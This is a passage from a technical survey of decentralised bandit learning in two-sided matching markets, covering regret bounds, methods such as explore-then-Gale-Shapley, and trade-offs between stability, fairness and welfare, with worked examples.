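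With long enough episodes, the players are in a stable matching at any sufficiently late time with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The guarantee does not cover which stable matching they reach, how long they take, or how much they lose in the meantime. Etesami and Srikant expect convergence to be slow, because it can take exponential time in the worst case even when players know their preferences.

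Shah and colleagues reach the player-optimal matching with equally little information about the other players, but their players receive rewards without noise. Each player remembers an arm and its value. A content player keeps to that arm and occasionally experiments. If the player's reward drops, it waits one more round, and if the reward is still low, it becomes discontent and leaves the market, only rarely trying to get back in. A player who finds something better is more likely to accept it when the improvement is larger.

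Players who drop out help the market escape from poor stable matchings. In the market where three players who knew their preferences kept cycling, suppose they have settled on their second choices, p1 with a2, p2 with a3 and p3 with a1. If p3 drops out, p2 can move up to a1 and p1 to a3, and p3 can then return to a2, so that everyone has their favourite arm. If p3 drops out of this new matching, neither of the others has any reason to move to a2.

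The process is slow. Shah and colleagues simulated a market with three players and three arms from 1,000 starting points, with an experimentation rate of 0.001. At that rate, a content player tries another arm about once in 1,000 rounds and deliberately stays single about once in a million. The share of runs in some stable matching levelled off within 10,000 rounds, while the share in the player-optimal one kept rising. They prove that the process converges, but not how quickly.

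Noise would be a serious problem for these players because they treat any reward below the remembered one as a sign that something has changed. Two disappointing jobs in a row, for example, could make an employer abandon a good freelancer. *Trial-and-Error Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets* (Shah, Ferguson and Marden, 2024) keeps the noise-free rewards but extends the approach to arms that must learn their own preferences. It also shows that arms who know the players' rule can steer the market to the stable matching that is best for the arms.

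## Exploring in turn and then matching, from 2021

Under CA-UCB, players get samples only when their rivals happen to leave an arm open. Liu, Mania and Jordan's rotating platform avoids this by sending the players to different arms in each round, but it has to know T and Δ. From 2021 on, several papers had players run a similar rotation themselves, then find partners by making real proposals. This approach eventually removed the exponential constant from the guarantees and leads every player to its best stable partner.

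### A little exploration in every phase

Basu and colleagues published the earliest of these methods, phased explore-then-commit, in the same paper as UCB-D4. The players first number themselves from 1 to N. They then use these numbers to step through the arms in a staggered order, so no two players approach the same arm at the same time while exploring.

The game then runs in phases, with phase i lasting 2^i rounds. The players start each phase with ⌊i^ε⌋ passes through all K arms, where ε is a number they agree on in advance. For the rest of the phase they run Gale-Shapley with real proposals, using their averages from all the exploration so far. They see only their own outcomes and don't need to know T or Δ. Regret against the player-optimal matching grows as K log^(1+ε) T, which is nearly logarithmic in T when ε is small.

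The players explore too little. With ε = 1, a game of a million rounds has 20 phases, and each player tries each arm about 190 times. If the noise has variance one and two arms are 0.1 apart, the player still has about one chance in six of ranking them wrongly. Doubling the length of the game adds one phase, with about 20 more tries per arm, but it also doubles the reward a player can lose from a wrong match.

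The extra tries eventually make the expected loss in a phase small, because their total grows with the square of the number of phases. But if the chance of an error after h tries is exp(−hΔ²/4), as in the bound for the rotating platform, that loss falls below one round only around phase 555, after some 10^167 rounds. The constant in the theorem is even larger, about 10^3,853 for the same values, and it grows as ε shrinks. Basu and colleagues left open whether any method for general markets could avoid such a constant.

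### Sending messages when only one side notices

*Matching in Multi-arm Bandit with Collision* (Zhang, Wang and Fang, 2022) removed it by having players explore until they are sure of their rankings and then signal this to one another by colliding on purpose, as in SIC-MMAB.

Players on a radio channel can all send messages to each other through collisions, because a collision blocks both players involved. In a matching market, a collision blocks only the player the arm prefers less, so a player can send a message only at an arm that ranks it above the receiver. A player whom every arm ranks first therefore cannot receive messages.

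Such a player doesn't need to hear from the others. If no arm ranks p4 above p1, then p4 can never take an arm away from p1, and p1's best stable partner doesn't depend on what p4 wants. Zhang and colleagues use this to sort the players into layers. The members of the top layer can all reach one another, directly or by passing messages along, and nobody outside the layer can reach any of them. They prove that every market has exactly one such group.

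In their example, four arms rank four players as follows.

| Arm | Ranking of the players |
|---|---|
| a1 | p1, p2, p3, p4 |
| a2 | p1, p2, p4, p3 |
| a3 | p2, p1, p3, p4 |
| a4 | p1, p2, p4, p3 |

Player p1 can signal to p2 at a1, and p2 can signal to p1 at a3. No arm ranks p3 or p4 above either of them, so p1 and p2 form the top layer. All four players explore until p1 and p2 are sure of their rankings. Both like a1 best, so p1 gets it and p2 moves on to a3, its second choice. Players p3 and p4 then test each arm to see which are taken. Both remaining arms rank p4 above p3, so p4 forms the next layer alone and takes a4, its favourite. Player p3 then takes a2.

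Regret per player is of order K log T / Δ², but the signalling takes many rounds. With five players, five arms and a million rounds, the players explore for 70 rounds at a time and then use 250 rounds to check whether everyone in the top layer is sure. For a gap of 0.1, the bound allows 224,000 rounds of exploration and about 960,000 rounds of communication, which together exceed the length of the game. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking less often and passing the signal around a circle of players instead of between every pair.

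The experiments used two markets with five players, five arms and a gap of 0.05, over 25 million rounds and 50 runs. The method had high regret early on but did better in the long run than CA-UCB and phased explore-then-commit, whose regret kept growing in proportion to time. CA-UCB sometimes settles on a stable matching that is not the players' best. Phased explore-then-commit ran with ε = 0.2, which by its formula means one try per arm in each phase, or about 24 tries of each arm in 25 million rounds.

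### Explore-then-Gale-Shapley

Kong and Li independently reached the same order of regret with a much less demanding check, but to do so they assume that every player can see who got which arm. Their method, explore-then-Gale-Shapley, has four stages.

1. The players number themselves. They all approach a1, and the winner takes number 1 and moves to a2. The rest approach a1 again, the next winner takes number 2, and so on for N rounds. A player's number is therefore its place in a1's ranking.
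2. The players explore on a rota, stepping through the K arms in a staggered cycle. They do this for 2 rounds, then 4, then 8, doubling each time.
3. After each of these blocks comes one round in which they check whether everyone is ready. A player who is sure of its ranking approaches the arm that has its own number, and the others approach nobody. If N arms have a player in that round, everyone knows that everyone is ready, and they all stop exploring together.
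4. The players make their final proposals. Each approaches the arm with its highest average and moves down its list whenever it loses a collision. When nobody loses any more, they stay where they are for the rest of the game.

A player puts an interval of ±√(6 log T / n) around the average of each arm, where n is the number of times it has tried that arm. It is ready when the intervals of its best N arms don't overlap and those of all the other arms lie below them. The order of the other arms doesn't matter, so two weak freelancers of nearly equal quality don't delay anyone. This is because an arm that has received a proposal always keeps somebody, so once the proposals have reached N different arms, all N players have partners and the process stops.

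The rota succeeds where the UCB platform fails because its exploration doesn't depend on the outcome of the matching. On the UCB platform, a high confidence bound only moves an arm up a player's list, and the player may still never get the arm. This is how p3 in Liu, Mania and Jordan's market kept overrating a1. On a rota, p3 gets its turns with a1 whatever the others prefer. Once all the rankings are right, Gale-Shapley with the players proposing gives each player its best stable partner.

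### How long the rota lasts

Kong and Li's constants follow from the intervals. If every average lies within one margin of the truth, two arms with a gap of Δ have separate intervals once four margins add up to less than Δ. This takes 96 log T / Δ² tries of each arm, or K times as many rounds. The blocks double in length, so the players may overshoot by a factor of two. The full bound on a player's regret is

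(192K log T / Δ² + log(192K log T / Δ²) + N + N² + 2NK) × (value of its best stable partner)

For five arms and a million rounds, with gaps measured in standard deviations of a single reward, the first term works out as follows.

| | Δ = 0.5 | Δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tries of each arm that guarantee readiness | 5,305 | 132,629 |
| Rounds on the rota for that many tries | 26,526 | 663,145 |
| Rounds until the end of that block | 32,766 | 1,048,574 |
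| The theorem's limit, 192K log T / Δ² | 53,052 | 1,326,290 |

With the wider gap, exploration takes at most about 3% of the game. With the narrower gap, the guarantee sets no useful limit on exploration, because the block in which the players are certain to be ready ends after the game does.

The averages are usually much closer to the truth than the intervals allow, so the players usually need only about a quarter as many tries. With a gap of 0.1, they would normally stop after 262,142 rounds, a little over a quarter of the game. By comparison, Liu, Mania and Jordan's formula gives a rotation of only about 18,900 rounds for a platform that knows Δ, with five players. Much of the difference arises because the players don't know Δ and have to keep going until they are nearly certain.

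The method also doesn't help a player whose rival has trouble deciding between arms. In Liu, Mania and Jordan's two-player market, p1's arms are only 0.01 apart, so in a game of 10,000 rounds p1 never becomes sure which is better. The players keep rotating to the end, and p2 gets its worthless arm in half of all rounds. p2's regret is 5,000, which is more than if the rotation had been fixed at the best length.

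### Leaving the rota early

A player can also delay the others on purpose, as Kong and Li point out in a later paper, *Improved Bandits in Many-to-one Matching Markets with Incentive Compatibility*. Suppose a player values five arms at 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and its best stable partner is the arm it values at 0.1. If it never signals that it is ready, it stays on the rota and averages 0.5 per round instead of 0.1. Over a million rounds it gains about 400,000, while a player with the same values whose stable partner is worth 0.9 loses as much.

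The remedy is to let players leave the rota one by one. Once a player finds the best arm still open to it, the player reports that arm and stays there. Players the arm ranks lower then remove it from their lists. If a player the arm ranks higher later reports the same arm, the player already there goes back to exploring the arms left on its own list. In effect, the players run Gale-Shapley from the start and learn only what they need for the next proposal. A platform can coordinate this, or the players can do it themselves by exchanging reports at the end of increasingly long phases.

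When each arm serves one player, the regret bound is of order N²K log T / Δ², which for five players is 25 times the order of the earlier bound. This increase is partly offset because Δ now covers only the arms from a player's favorite down to the one ranked just below their best stable partner.

Kong and Li's guarantee that misreporting cannot improve a player's final arm doesn't cover what the player earns before reaching that arm, so a player can still earn more by misreporting. In the version of the three-player market where p3 likes a1 best and a3 second, honest play gives p3 arm a3. If p3 instead always claims to be unsure, p1 settles on a1 and p2 on a2. Arm a1 prefers p3 to p1, so a1 stays on p3's list. The rota then repeatedly gives p3 one round with a1, one with a3 and one with nothing. If a1 is worth 1 to p3 and a3 is worth 0.2, p3 averages 0.4 per round instead of 0.2, and p1 loses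 a1 a third of the time. The new rules make stalling less profitable in many markets but don't rule it out.

Leaving the rota early protects a player only from rivals that its arm ranks below it, so it doesn't always help against a rival that is honestly undecided either. In the two-player market, p2 can leave the rota and settle on a2, but a2 ranks p1 higher, so p1 can keep interrupting p2 while p1 is still working out which arm it prefers.

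### Many arms and few players

An employer on a freelancing site may have thousands of candidates and only a few rivals. A rota that gives every candidate the same number of tries is wasteful in such a market. Kong, Wang and Li (2024), in *Improved Analysis for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets*, reduced the bound to order

N² log T / Δ² + K log T / Δ

The number of arms now multiplies only 1/Δ, as it does for a learner without rivals. A full rota cannot achieve this because it tries every arm about log T / Δ² times. Players have to stop trying clearly worse arms while still deciding between close ones.

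For five players, 100 arms, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the old expression is about 138,000 and the new one about 48,000, ignoring constant factors. With five arms, the old expression is about 6,900 and the new one about 35,000. The new bound is an improvement only when K is larger than roughly N². It also remains above the known lower bound, whose 1/Δ² term grows with N rather than N². In markets that meet UCB-D4's requirements, the same paper removes this difference for Liu, Mania and Jordan's UCB platform, with regret of order N log T / Δ² + K log T / Δ.

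A fixed rota makes even less sense if the arms change from round to round, as when each freelancer's current offer has a different mix of features. In *Bandit in Contextual Matching Markets* (2026), Lin, Mauras and colleagues have players learn how much they value each feature. The algorithm explores only in rounds when some player's estimates are poor for the features on offer, and it then makes as many useful pairings at once as it can. In all other rounds it runs Gale-Shapley on the current estimates. It starts with a guess at the gap and lowers the guess if too many comparisons remain unclear. *Adaptive Bandit Algorithms for Contextual Matching Markets* (2026) proves that the limit on exploration rounds for a given guess grows with the number of players times the number of features and doesn't depend on the number of arms. Regret is of order log² T / Δ².

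### Which side should propose

All these methods have the players propose, although only the arms know their own preferences. Hosseini, Roy and Zhang argue in *Putting Gale & Shapley to Work* that letting the arms propose is better when samples are scarce and the aim is a stable matching.

In the paper's example, players p1 and p2 both prefer arm a1 to arm a2. Arm a1 prefers p1 and a2 prefers p2, so the only stable matching pairs p1 with a1 and p2 with a2. Suppose p1 wrongly believes that a2 is better. If the players propose, p1 proposes to a2 and p2 to a1, and both arms accept because they have no other offers. This matching is unstable because p1 and a1 actually prefer each other to their partners. If the arms propose, a1 proposes to p1 and a2 to p2. Each player gets only one offer, so p1's mistake doesn't change the matching, which is stable.

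Hosseini and his co-authors prove that in markets that meet UCB-D4's condition, any set of estimates that gives a stable matching when the players propose also gives one when the arms propose. For general markets, they prove a weaker result, that the upper bound on the chance of instability is smaller when the arms propose.

Letting the arms propose also reduces the number of samples needed. A player that holds one offer and receives another tries both arms until it knows which is better, and never tries an arm that hasn't proposed to it. With 20 players and 20 arms, at most 381 of the 400 player-arm pairs need samples, and the number can be zero if the arms' first choices all differ. In simulations of 200 random markets of that size, this method found stable matchings far more often than CA-UCB or a uniform rota.

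In markets with several stable matchings, this leaves the players in the one that is worst for them. In Liu, Mania and Jordan's three-player market, the arms could match everyone without any sampling, but p1 and p2 would be left with their second choices permanently. Players with a long horizon should therefore explore and make the proposals themselves. If there is only one stable matching, they lose nothing by waiting for offers, and in simulations of such markets their regret vanished sooner when they waited.

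Kong and Li also have the arms propose when an arm can take several players and has preferences over combinations of them. They require only that an arm which accepts a player as part of a group would still accept that player if someone else in the group dropped out. A plain rota can fail in these markets because an arm may refuse a player even when no other player wants that arm. Their method has regret of order NK log T / Δ², but only against the player-pessimal matching. If each arm instead takes its highest-ranked players up to a fixed capacity, explore-then-Gale-Shapley keeps its original bound, provided the number of players is at most K times the smallest capacity.

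### Exploring in a housing market

The same combination of rota and matching works when the arms have no preferences. In Lin's housing market, N players own one house each, and collisions are all-lose. The benchmark is the allocation produced by top trading cycles. In this procedure, each player points to the owner of its favourite house. At least one cycle must form, and the players in it trade houses and leave. The remaining players repeat the process with the remaining houses until everyone has one. With strict preferences, there is only one allocation that no group of players can improve on by trading their own houses among themselves, so the optimal and pessimal benchmarks are the same.

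The players get their numbers from the houses, and the rota and intervals are the same as Kong and Li's. The players check readiness over N rounds, one house per round. Everyone who is ready applies for that round's house, including its owner, who sees and counts the applications. An owner who counts N knows that exploration is over. The players then find the trading cycles by proposing in a chain. Regret is at most of order N log T / Δ².

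Lin also proves that no decentralised method can improve on this order in every market. In the proof, the players form a ring, and each player's favourite house belongs to the next player. One player, called the victim, values its favourite at 1/2 and every other house at 1/4. The other players value their favourites at 1/2 and every other house at 1/2 − Δ.

Each of the other N − 1 players has to make sure that the victim's favourite is not in fact the best house for it too. As with players who share a common ranking, this takes on the order of log T / Δ² successful tries, and no two players can make them in the same round. The victim can't protect itself by staying put, because a collision teaches the other player nothing and the try still has to happen later. In each of these rounds the victim must therefore give up the house and loses at least 1/4. Over a long game, its regret is at least

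(N − 1) log T / (16Δ²)

In the ranked markets, the players whom the arms liked least had this kind of loss. Here, the affected player loses only because it has strong preferences and its rivals are nearly indifferent, not because it has a low rank.

The upper and lower bounds are of the same order, but their values are far apart. For 20 players, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the lower bound is about 1,640 and the main term of the upper bound is 5.3 million. Under top trading cycles, players have no reason to lie when preferences are known, but Lin leaves open whether they could gain by manipulating the learning process.

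### What the players must share

The methods differ in how much the players see and in what they have to settle before the game starts.

| Method | What a player observes | What players agree on beforehand | Benchmark | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phased explore-then-commit | Its own outcome | N, starting time, length of phases, ε | Player-optimal | K log^(1+ε) T, plus a constant exponential in a power of 1/Δ |
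| Layers with collision signals | Its own outcome | N, T, starting time, order of signalling | Player-optimal | K log T / Δ² |
| Explore-then-Gale-Shapley | Its own reward and all matches | N, T, starting time, rota | Player-optimal | K log T / Δ² |
| Leaving the rota early | Its own reward, all matches and the others' reports | N, T, starting time, rota | Player-optimal | N²K log T / Δ² |
| Housing-market rota | Its own outcome, applications for its house, which houses remain | T, starting time, numbering of houses | The allocation no group can improve on | N log T / Δ² |

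One objection is that players who share a numbering, a clock and a rota are not really independent. Boursier and Perchet made this criticism of synchronised radio devices, and it applies at least as strongly to rival employers. A site that can get all the employers to follow one timetable could perhaps just as well assign the freelancers itself.

The reply is that the players agree on a procedure once and then make their own choices. Basu and colleagues explicitly allow a common protocol in their definition of a decentralised market, and Lin describes shared identifiers and a global clock as standard assumptions. The players' identifying numbers come from one arm's ranking. Players don't have to disclose their rewards, and under explore-then-Gale-Shapley, each player reveals only whether it is ready before the final proposals begin. Kong and Li add that players on a site like Upwork could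 see the matches in workers' public job histories, though they would like to remove the requirement that players observe matches.

This answers the objection that somebody has to control the market in every round, but not the objection about timing. The rota works only if everyone starts together and nobody joins later. A newcomer at the same point in the rota as another player would collide with it round after round, and the readiness check would still use the old N. Employers arrive when they have work to hand out, so for freelancing sites a simultaneous start with no later arrivals is the least realistic assumption in the table, and every method listed depends on it.

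## Fairness and welfare, from 2021

Stable regret doesn't measure how good a player's stable partner is or how much value the market produces as a whole. A market with two players and two arms is enough to show that three questions are separate: who ends up with good partners, who loses reward during learning, and how large the total value is.

| | Value of a1 | Value of a2 |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
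| p2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Both arms prefer p1, so the only stable matching is p1 with a1 and p2 with a2. The players get 1.1 in total, of which p2 gets only 0.1. If they swapped arms, the total would be 1.7 and p2 would have 0.8, while p1 would lose just 0.1. But p1 and a1 would then be a blocking pair, so either someone has to enforce the swap or p2 has to pay for it.

Player p1 bears the loss from learning. According to the figure that Xu and colleagues give for a platform, p1 has to try a2 about 2,760 times in a million rounds to be sure that a1 is better. Player p2 gets a1 in those rounds, so p1 loses about 280 and p2 gains about 1,930. Player p2 therefore has negative regret, yet it earns about 102,000 over the whole game, while p1 earns almost a million.

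Stability can reduce total value by far more than this. Suppose p1 values a1 at 0.01, p2 values it at 1, a2 is worthless to both, and a1 prefers p1. The stable matching is then worth 0.01 instead of 1. *Stable Matching as Transport* (2024) shows that if both partners always value a match equally, any stable matching has at least half the highest possible total. For every pair in the matching with the highest total, at least one of the two must do at least as well in the stable matching, or they would leave their partners for each other.

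### Splitting the value of each match

Cen and Shah (2022), in *Regret, stability & fairness in matching markets with bandit learners*, examine the result that a platform cannot keep every matching stable and also guarantee everyone low regret against their best stable partner. A platform could cite this result to excuse poor outcomes for some users as unavoidable.

In their model, players and arms both learn, and the platform runs Gale-Shapley in every round on the upper confidence bounds they report. If the players' best stable matching differs from the arms' best, somebody on one side must do worse than their best stable match in almost every round. This would happen even if everyone knew their preferences from the start, so the loss comes more from a conflict of interest than from having to learn.

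The original claim by Liu, Mania and Jordan is narrower. It covers only the players' regret and applies to "a desirable class of centralized algorithms", such as their UCB platform, where one player's uncorrected error can keep two others from their best arms. Their explore-then-commit platform already had low player-optimal regret without payments, and Kong and Li later achieved it without a platform, using explore-then-Gale-Shapley. The claim therefore does little to justify treating some players badly. It better justifies disappointing one side of the market, though the platform still chooses which side.

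Cen and Shah's main remedy is a balanced transfer, in which whoever values the match more pays half the difference to the other. If an athlete values lessons with a coach at 10 and the coach values them at 4, the athlete pays 3 and both end up with 7. Both members of every possible pair now value their match equally. The pair with the highest value can't do better elsewhere, so they match, and then the best pair among those who remain matches for the same reason. This gives only one stable matching, so nobody's best stable partner conflicts with anyone else's.

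With this rule, every matching is stable under the reported values, everyone's regret grows as log T, and each round has at least half the highest possible welfare. These guarantees are weaker than they sound. Cen and Shah measure each round's welfare by the reported upper confidence bounds, which can be far too high early on. They call regret fair unless some participants have regret of order log T and others have more. By this definition, one of Xu and colleagues' schedules would count as fair, although one player loses about a hundred times as much as another. A market in which everyone's regret grew in proportion to T would also count as fair.

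The rule also requires a good deal from the participants:

- They must report values on a common scale, since a ranking is not enough to set the payments.
- They must report honestly. If the athlete claims to value the lessons at 6, the payment falls from 3 to 1. Cen and Shah leave this problem to future work.
- No two pairs may have the same total value, unless the platform breaks ties consistently.
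- The pairs' average values must be far enough apart to learn. Suppose a player values two arms at 1.0 and 0.5, and the arms value the player at 0.2 and 0.69. The player's own gap is 0.5, but the averages are 0.6 and 0.595.

The regret bound is of order N²K log T / Δ², where Δ is now the gap between these averages. With ten players, ten arms, a gap of 0.1 and typical settings, the bound for a game of a million rounds exceeds 30 million rounds' worth of loss.

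Cen and Shah also consider prices that are the same for every player. They prove that some pricing rule gives stability and low, fair regret if the players' values are bounded, but they do not guarantee high welfare. Their bound allows prices to differ by as much as 2B(K − 1), where B is the limit on the values. Prices that far apart would override the players' tastes. Every player would rank the arms by price alone, so the market would have only one stable matching.

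### Letting payments adjust

Balanced transfers still leave p2 badly off in the two-by-two market. Suppose each arm gains 0.05 from serving p1 and nothing from serving p2. The pair p1 and a1 has the highest average, 0.525, so they match, and p2 and a2 get 0.05 each. Player p2 would pay much more than half the difference to get a1, but the rule doesn't allow it.

In *Learning Equilibria in Matching Markets from Bandit Feedback* (2021), Jagadeesan, Wei and colleagues let the platform set any payment between partners. An outcome is stable only if no player and arm could both gain by pairing up at a payment they agree on. This is a stricter test than Cen and Shah's, under which a pair that leaves must still use the fixed rule. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proved in 1971 that when payments are unrestricted, every stable outcome has the highest possible total value.

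No platform can be exactly stable while it is still learning, so Jagadeesan and colleagues measure how far an outcome is from stability. For each group of participants, they take the most that the group could earn by matching among themselves and subtract what it earns now. The largest difference is the outcome's Subset Instability, which also equals the smallest subsidy that would remove everyone's reason to leave. The table applies this measure to the two-by-two market.

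| Outcome | p1 | p2 | a1 | a2 | Total | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 with a1, no payments | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.15 | 0.65 |
| p1 with a1, balanced transfers | 0.525 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.05 | 1.15 | 0.60 |
| p1 with a2, no payments | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.75 | 0.15 |
| p1 with a2, p2 pays a1 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.75 | 0 |

The third outcome already has the highest total, so a measure based on lost value would show no problem with it. However, p1 and a1 could earn 1.05 together but now get only 0.90, so they would need a subsidy of 0.15 to stay. If p2 pays that amount to a1 instead, the outcome is stable.

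Any payment from p2 to a1 between 0.15 and 0.75 would also be stable if p1 pays nothing. At 0.75, p2 keeps only 0.05, which is less than it had in the stable matching without payments. Letting participants pay each other freely maximises the total, but it doesn't ensure that the poorest participant gets much of it.

To learn such outcomes, the platform keeps upper confidence bounds on everyone's values and picks a matching and payments that would be stable if the bounds were the true values. True values are almost never above the bounds, so no group can do better by leaving than the bounds imply. Any remaining instability comes from overestimating the values of the pairs the platform matched, and matching those pairs provides new samples of their values.

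Total instability over T rounds is of order N√(nT), up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of participants on both sides and n is the most who take part in any one round. For 20 participants who are always present and a million rounds, this is about 89,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. No method can do much better in general. If the participants belong to five known types, with identical preferences within each type, the figure drops to about 22,000 and no longer grows with N, apart from a logarithmic factor.

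The platform has to see everyone's rewards, and Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that nobody distorts their feedback. A site that collects ratings would find it harder to ensure honest feedback than to see the rewards.

They also extend the measure to markets without payments. *Learning in Matching Games with Bandit Feedback* (Athanasopoulos and Dimitrakakis, 2025) uses a similar measure for markets where each matched pair plays a zero-sum game. The platform must learn whom to match and how each participant should play.

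### Total value and the worst-off participant

Markets without payments may still have several stable matchings. Hosseini and Zhang (2024), in *Bandit Learning in Matching Markets*, look for the one with the highest total value or the one that is best for the worst-off participant, counting both sides of the market. Their example has four players, four arms and four stable matchings.

| Stable matching | Each player gets | Each arm gets | Total | Worst-off gets |
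|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player-optimal | 3.5 | 0.5 | 16 | 0.5 |
| Players' second choices | 2.5 | 1.7 or 1.8 | 17 | 1.7 |
| Players' third choices | 1.5 | 3.0 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Arm-optimal | 0.5 | 3.5 | 16 | 0.5 |

Gale-Shapley can only find the first or the last of these, which are the worst by both measures.

The new goals require more precise estimates. Ranking the options correctly is enough to find the player-optimal matching, but to compare totals the platform must also know the values themselves. Hosseini and Zhang give an example in which the estimates rank everything correctly but put one matching's total at 4.6 instead of 3.3, so that it wrongly beats a better one. Their proof requires every estimate to be accurate to within δ/(4N), where N is the number of players and δ is the difference between the two best totals. With ten players and a difference of 1, that is 0.025. Helping the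 worst-off participant requires comparing different people's values, which may be closer together than any one person's.

Their algorithm follows phased explore-then-commit, but in each phase it picks the stable matching that looks best for the chosen goal. Regret for total value is of order N² log T, up to smaller factors, and regret for the worst-off participant is of order N log T. The hidden constants are again enormous because the players explore too little. In a million rounds, each player tries each arm only about 70 times. Assuming an unspecified factor in the proof is 1, the constant would be about 10^897 even if every estimate could be off by as much as 0.5.

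The simulations are more encouraging. Hosseini and Zhang simulated 200 random markets at each of three sizes (5, 10 and 15 players), and both kinds of regret fell towards zero as exploration increased. But each participant's values were a whole unit apart, which made learning easy.

A fair stable matching can also be defined in more than one way. *Fair Stable Matching* (2026) finds that the best matchings by one common measure do poorly on others. It proposes scoring a matching by the product of everyone's utilities, which depend on how highly they rank their partners, so that one very bad match lowers the score sharply. In 100,000 random markets per setting, the stable matching with the highest product did better overall than those chosen by three standard measures. The paper assumes that preferences are known.

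The two-by-two market has only one stable matching, so neither of Hosseini and Zhang's goals would help p2 there. Without payments, giving p2 more than 0.1 requires giving up stability.

Work on radio channels can do that freely because channels have no preferences and so won't leave with another player. *My Fair Bandit* (2020) aims for the highest possible reward for the worst-off player. By this measure, swapping the arms would be right, since it raises the lowest reward from 0.1 to 0.8. The players don't communicate, which makes this goal harder than maximising the total. Usually only one allocation has the highest total, but several may be equally good for the worst-off player, because the others can often trade places without falling below that player's reward. The players then have to agree on one. The method sets a target reward, and the players move between arms until everyone has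 an arm worth at least that much.

*Heterogeneous Multi-player Multi-armed Bandits* (2021) gives a method that works for either goal. *Near-Optimal Privacy-Preserving Learning for Max-Min Fair Multi-Agent Bandits* (2023) shows that regret for the worst-off player must grow at least as fast as log T, as it does for a single learner.

### Sharing when a player is indifferent

Most guarantees on player-optimal regret fail if a player likes two arms equally. *Stable Matching with Ties* (Lin, Merlis and colleagues, 2024) shows that with such ties there may be no stable matching that is best for every player. Suppose all arms rank p1 first, p2 second and p3 third. Player p1 values a1 and a2 at 1 each, p2 wants only a1, and p3 wants only a2. If p1 takes a1, p3 gets a2 and p2 gets nothing. If p1 takes a2, p2 gets a1 and p3 gets nothing, so neither matching is best for both p2 and p3.

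Each of the three gets 1 in some stable matching, and Lin and colleagues call this value its optimal stable share. No single matching gives all three their shares, but a platform can alternate between the two stable matchings, so that on average p1 gets its full share and p2 and p3 each get half of theirs.

In larger markets, alternating between stable matchings can work badly. Lin and colleagues construct markets with N players where any such schedule leaves someone with at most 2/N of their share, which is 2% for 100 players. Half the players in these markets have high priority, and every stable matching satisfies at most one of the other half, although an unstable matching could satisfy all of them at once.

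A schedule that also uses unstable matchings can guarantee every player a fraction of about 1/log₂ N, which is at least one eighth for 100 players. Lin and colleagues prove that no schedule can guarantee, in every market, a fraction that shrinks more slowly as N grows.

Their algorithm makes m copies of each arm, with m a little larger than log₂ N, and runs Gale-Shapley on the copies. Players who are indifferent take lower-numbered copies first. The first copies form one matching, the second copies another, and so on. The platform uses each matching equally often. In the three-player market, m is 3, and p1 gets the first copy of a1, p2 the second copy of a1, and p3 the first copy of a2. So p1 and p3 have their arms in the first matching, and p2 has a1 in the second. The platform can also fill idle places by giving a spare arm to a player who has it in another matching.

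The loss falls on p1, who would get 1 in every round of any stable matching but now has to sit out at least a third of the time. In the second matching, a1 serves p2 although a1 prefers p1, who is idle. Lin and colleagues count this as internally stable because they consider only the players matched in that round. The schedule therefore requires a platform that can keep idle players out. However, players have no reason to lie about known preferences, since a false report can't improve what the schedule gives them.

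When values are unknown, the platform can't easily distinguish a tie from a small gap. Lin and colleagues have it run a version of explore-then-Gale-Shapley in which the rota lasts at most T₀ rounds. If some player's order is still unclear by then, the platform uses the sharing schedule instead, and regret is measured against the guaranteed fraction of each player's share. One choice of T₀ keeps this regret to order T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3). With five arms and a million rounds, the rota can last up to about 41,000 rounds, and the platform is guaranteed to detect a strict order only if the gap is above 0.4.

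A longer rota can detect smaller gaps but loses more if the arms are tied. Lin and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable, using two markets that differ only in how much the top player values one arm. Any method that has low regret whenever the relevant gap is at least of order T^(−1/2+δ) must lose on the order of T^(1−2δ) in some tied market. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, a method that handles gaps of about 0.03 loses on the order of 1,000 if there is a tie, and one that handles gaps of 0.004 loses about 63,000. More computing power would not help, because the platform lacks information about the top player's values.

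### Whether stability is the right benchmark

Most of the literature uses stability as its benchmark because, without it, participants who can do better together may leave the market. Hosseini and Zhang add that a stable matching removes the incentive to scramble for partners in secondary markets. It also rules out what *Adaptive Bandit Algorithms for Contextual Matching Markets* calls justified envy. In a stable matching, player p2 may envy p1 for having a1, but only if a1 prefers p1 to p2. Where prices can adjust, stability also brings high welfare. *High Welfare Matching Markets via Descending Price* (2022) proves that outcomes stable to within a factor of k achieve at least 1/k of the best expected total welfare.

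One reply is that people may stay in a market that serves them badly. Cen and Shah give an extreme example in which everyone bears a cost equal to the full value they expect from their match. Every matching is then stable, because every alternative is also worth nothing after the cost, and a platform could pursue any goal without losing anyone. The argument about envy also depends on whether the arms have good reasons for their rankings. p2's envy seems reasonable if freelancers prefer p1 only because it joined the site first, but much less so if they prefer p1 because it treats them better.

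The main objection to stability is that it can waste value, but it can also reduce the number of matches. *Note on the size of a stable matching* (2025) shows that a stable matching may have only half as many pairs as the largest matching that everyone would accept. The two-by-two market is an example if p2 would rather have no partner than a2. The stable matching then has one pair, and swapping the arms would give two.

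Defenders of stability can answer that the better matching is not really available if nobody can enforce it. Player p1 would leave for a1, and p2 would be no better off. Players on a rota also accept unstable matchings for thousands of rounds, but they expect better partners afterwards, whereas p1 would permanently lose 0.1 in every round. This answer is convincing for freelancing sites, where both sides can refuse a match, but much less so for radio channels or for a company that assigns jobs to its own staff.

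Payments can make a fairer matching last, but they may have to be large. *Fairness--Stability Trade-offs in Many-to-One Matching* (2026) studies firms that each hire several workers. Suppose a worker would produce 10 at the best firm for them and 7 at the firm a fairness rule assigns them to. If the wage stays the same, the assigned firm has 3 less output to pay it from. If that firm cuts the wage, other firms gain more by hiring the worker away.

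## When both sides are learning, from 2023

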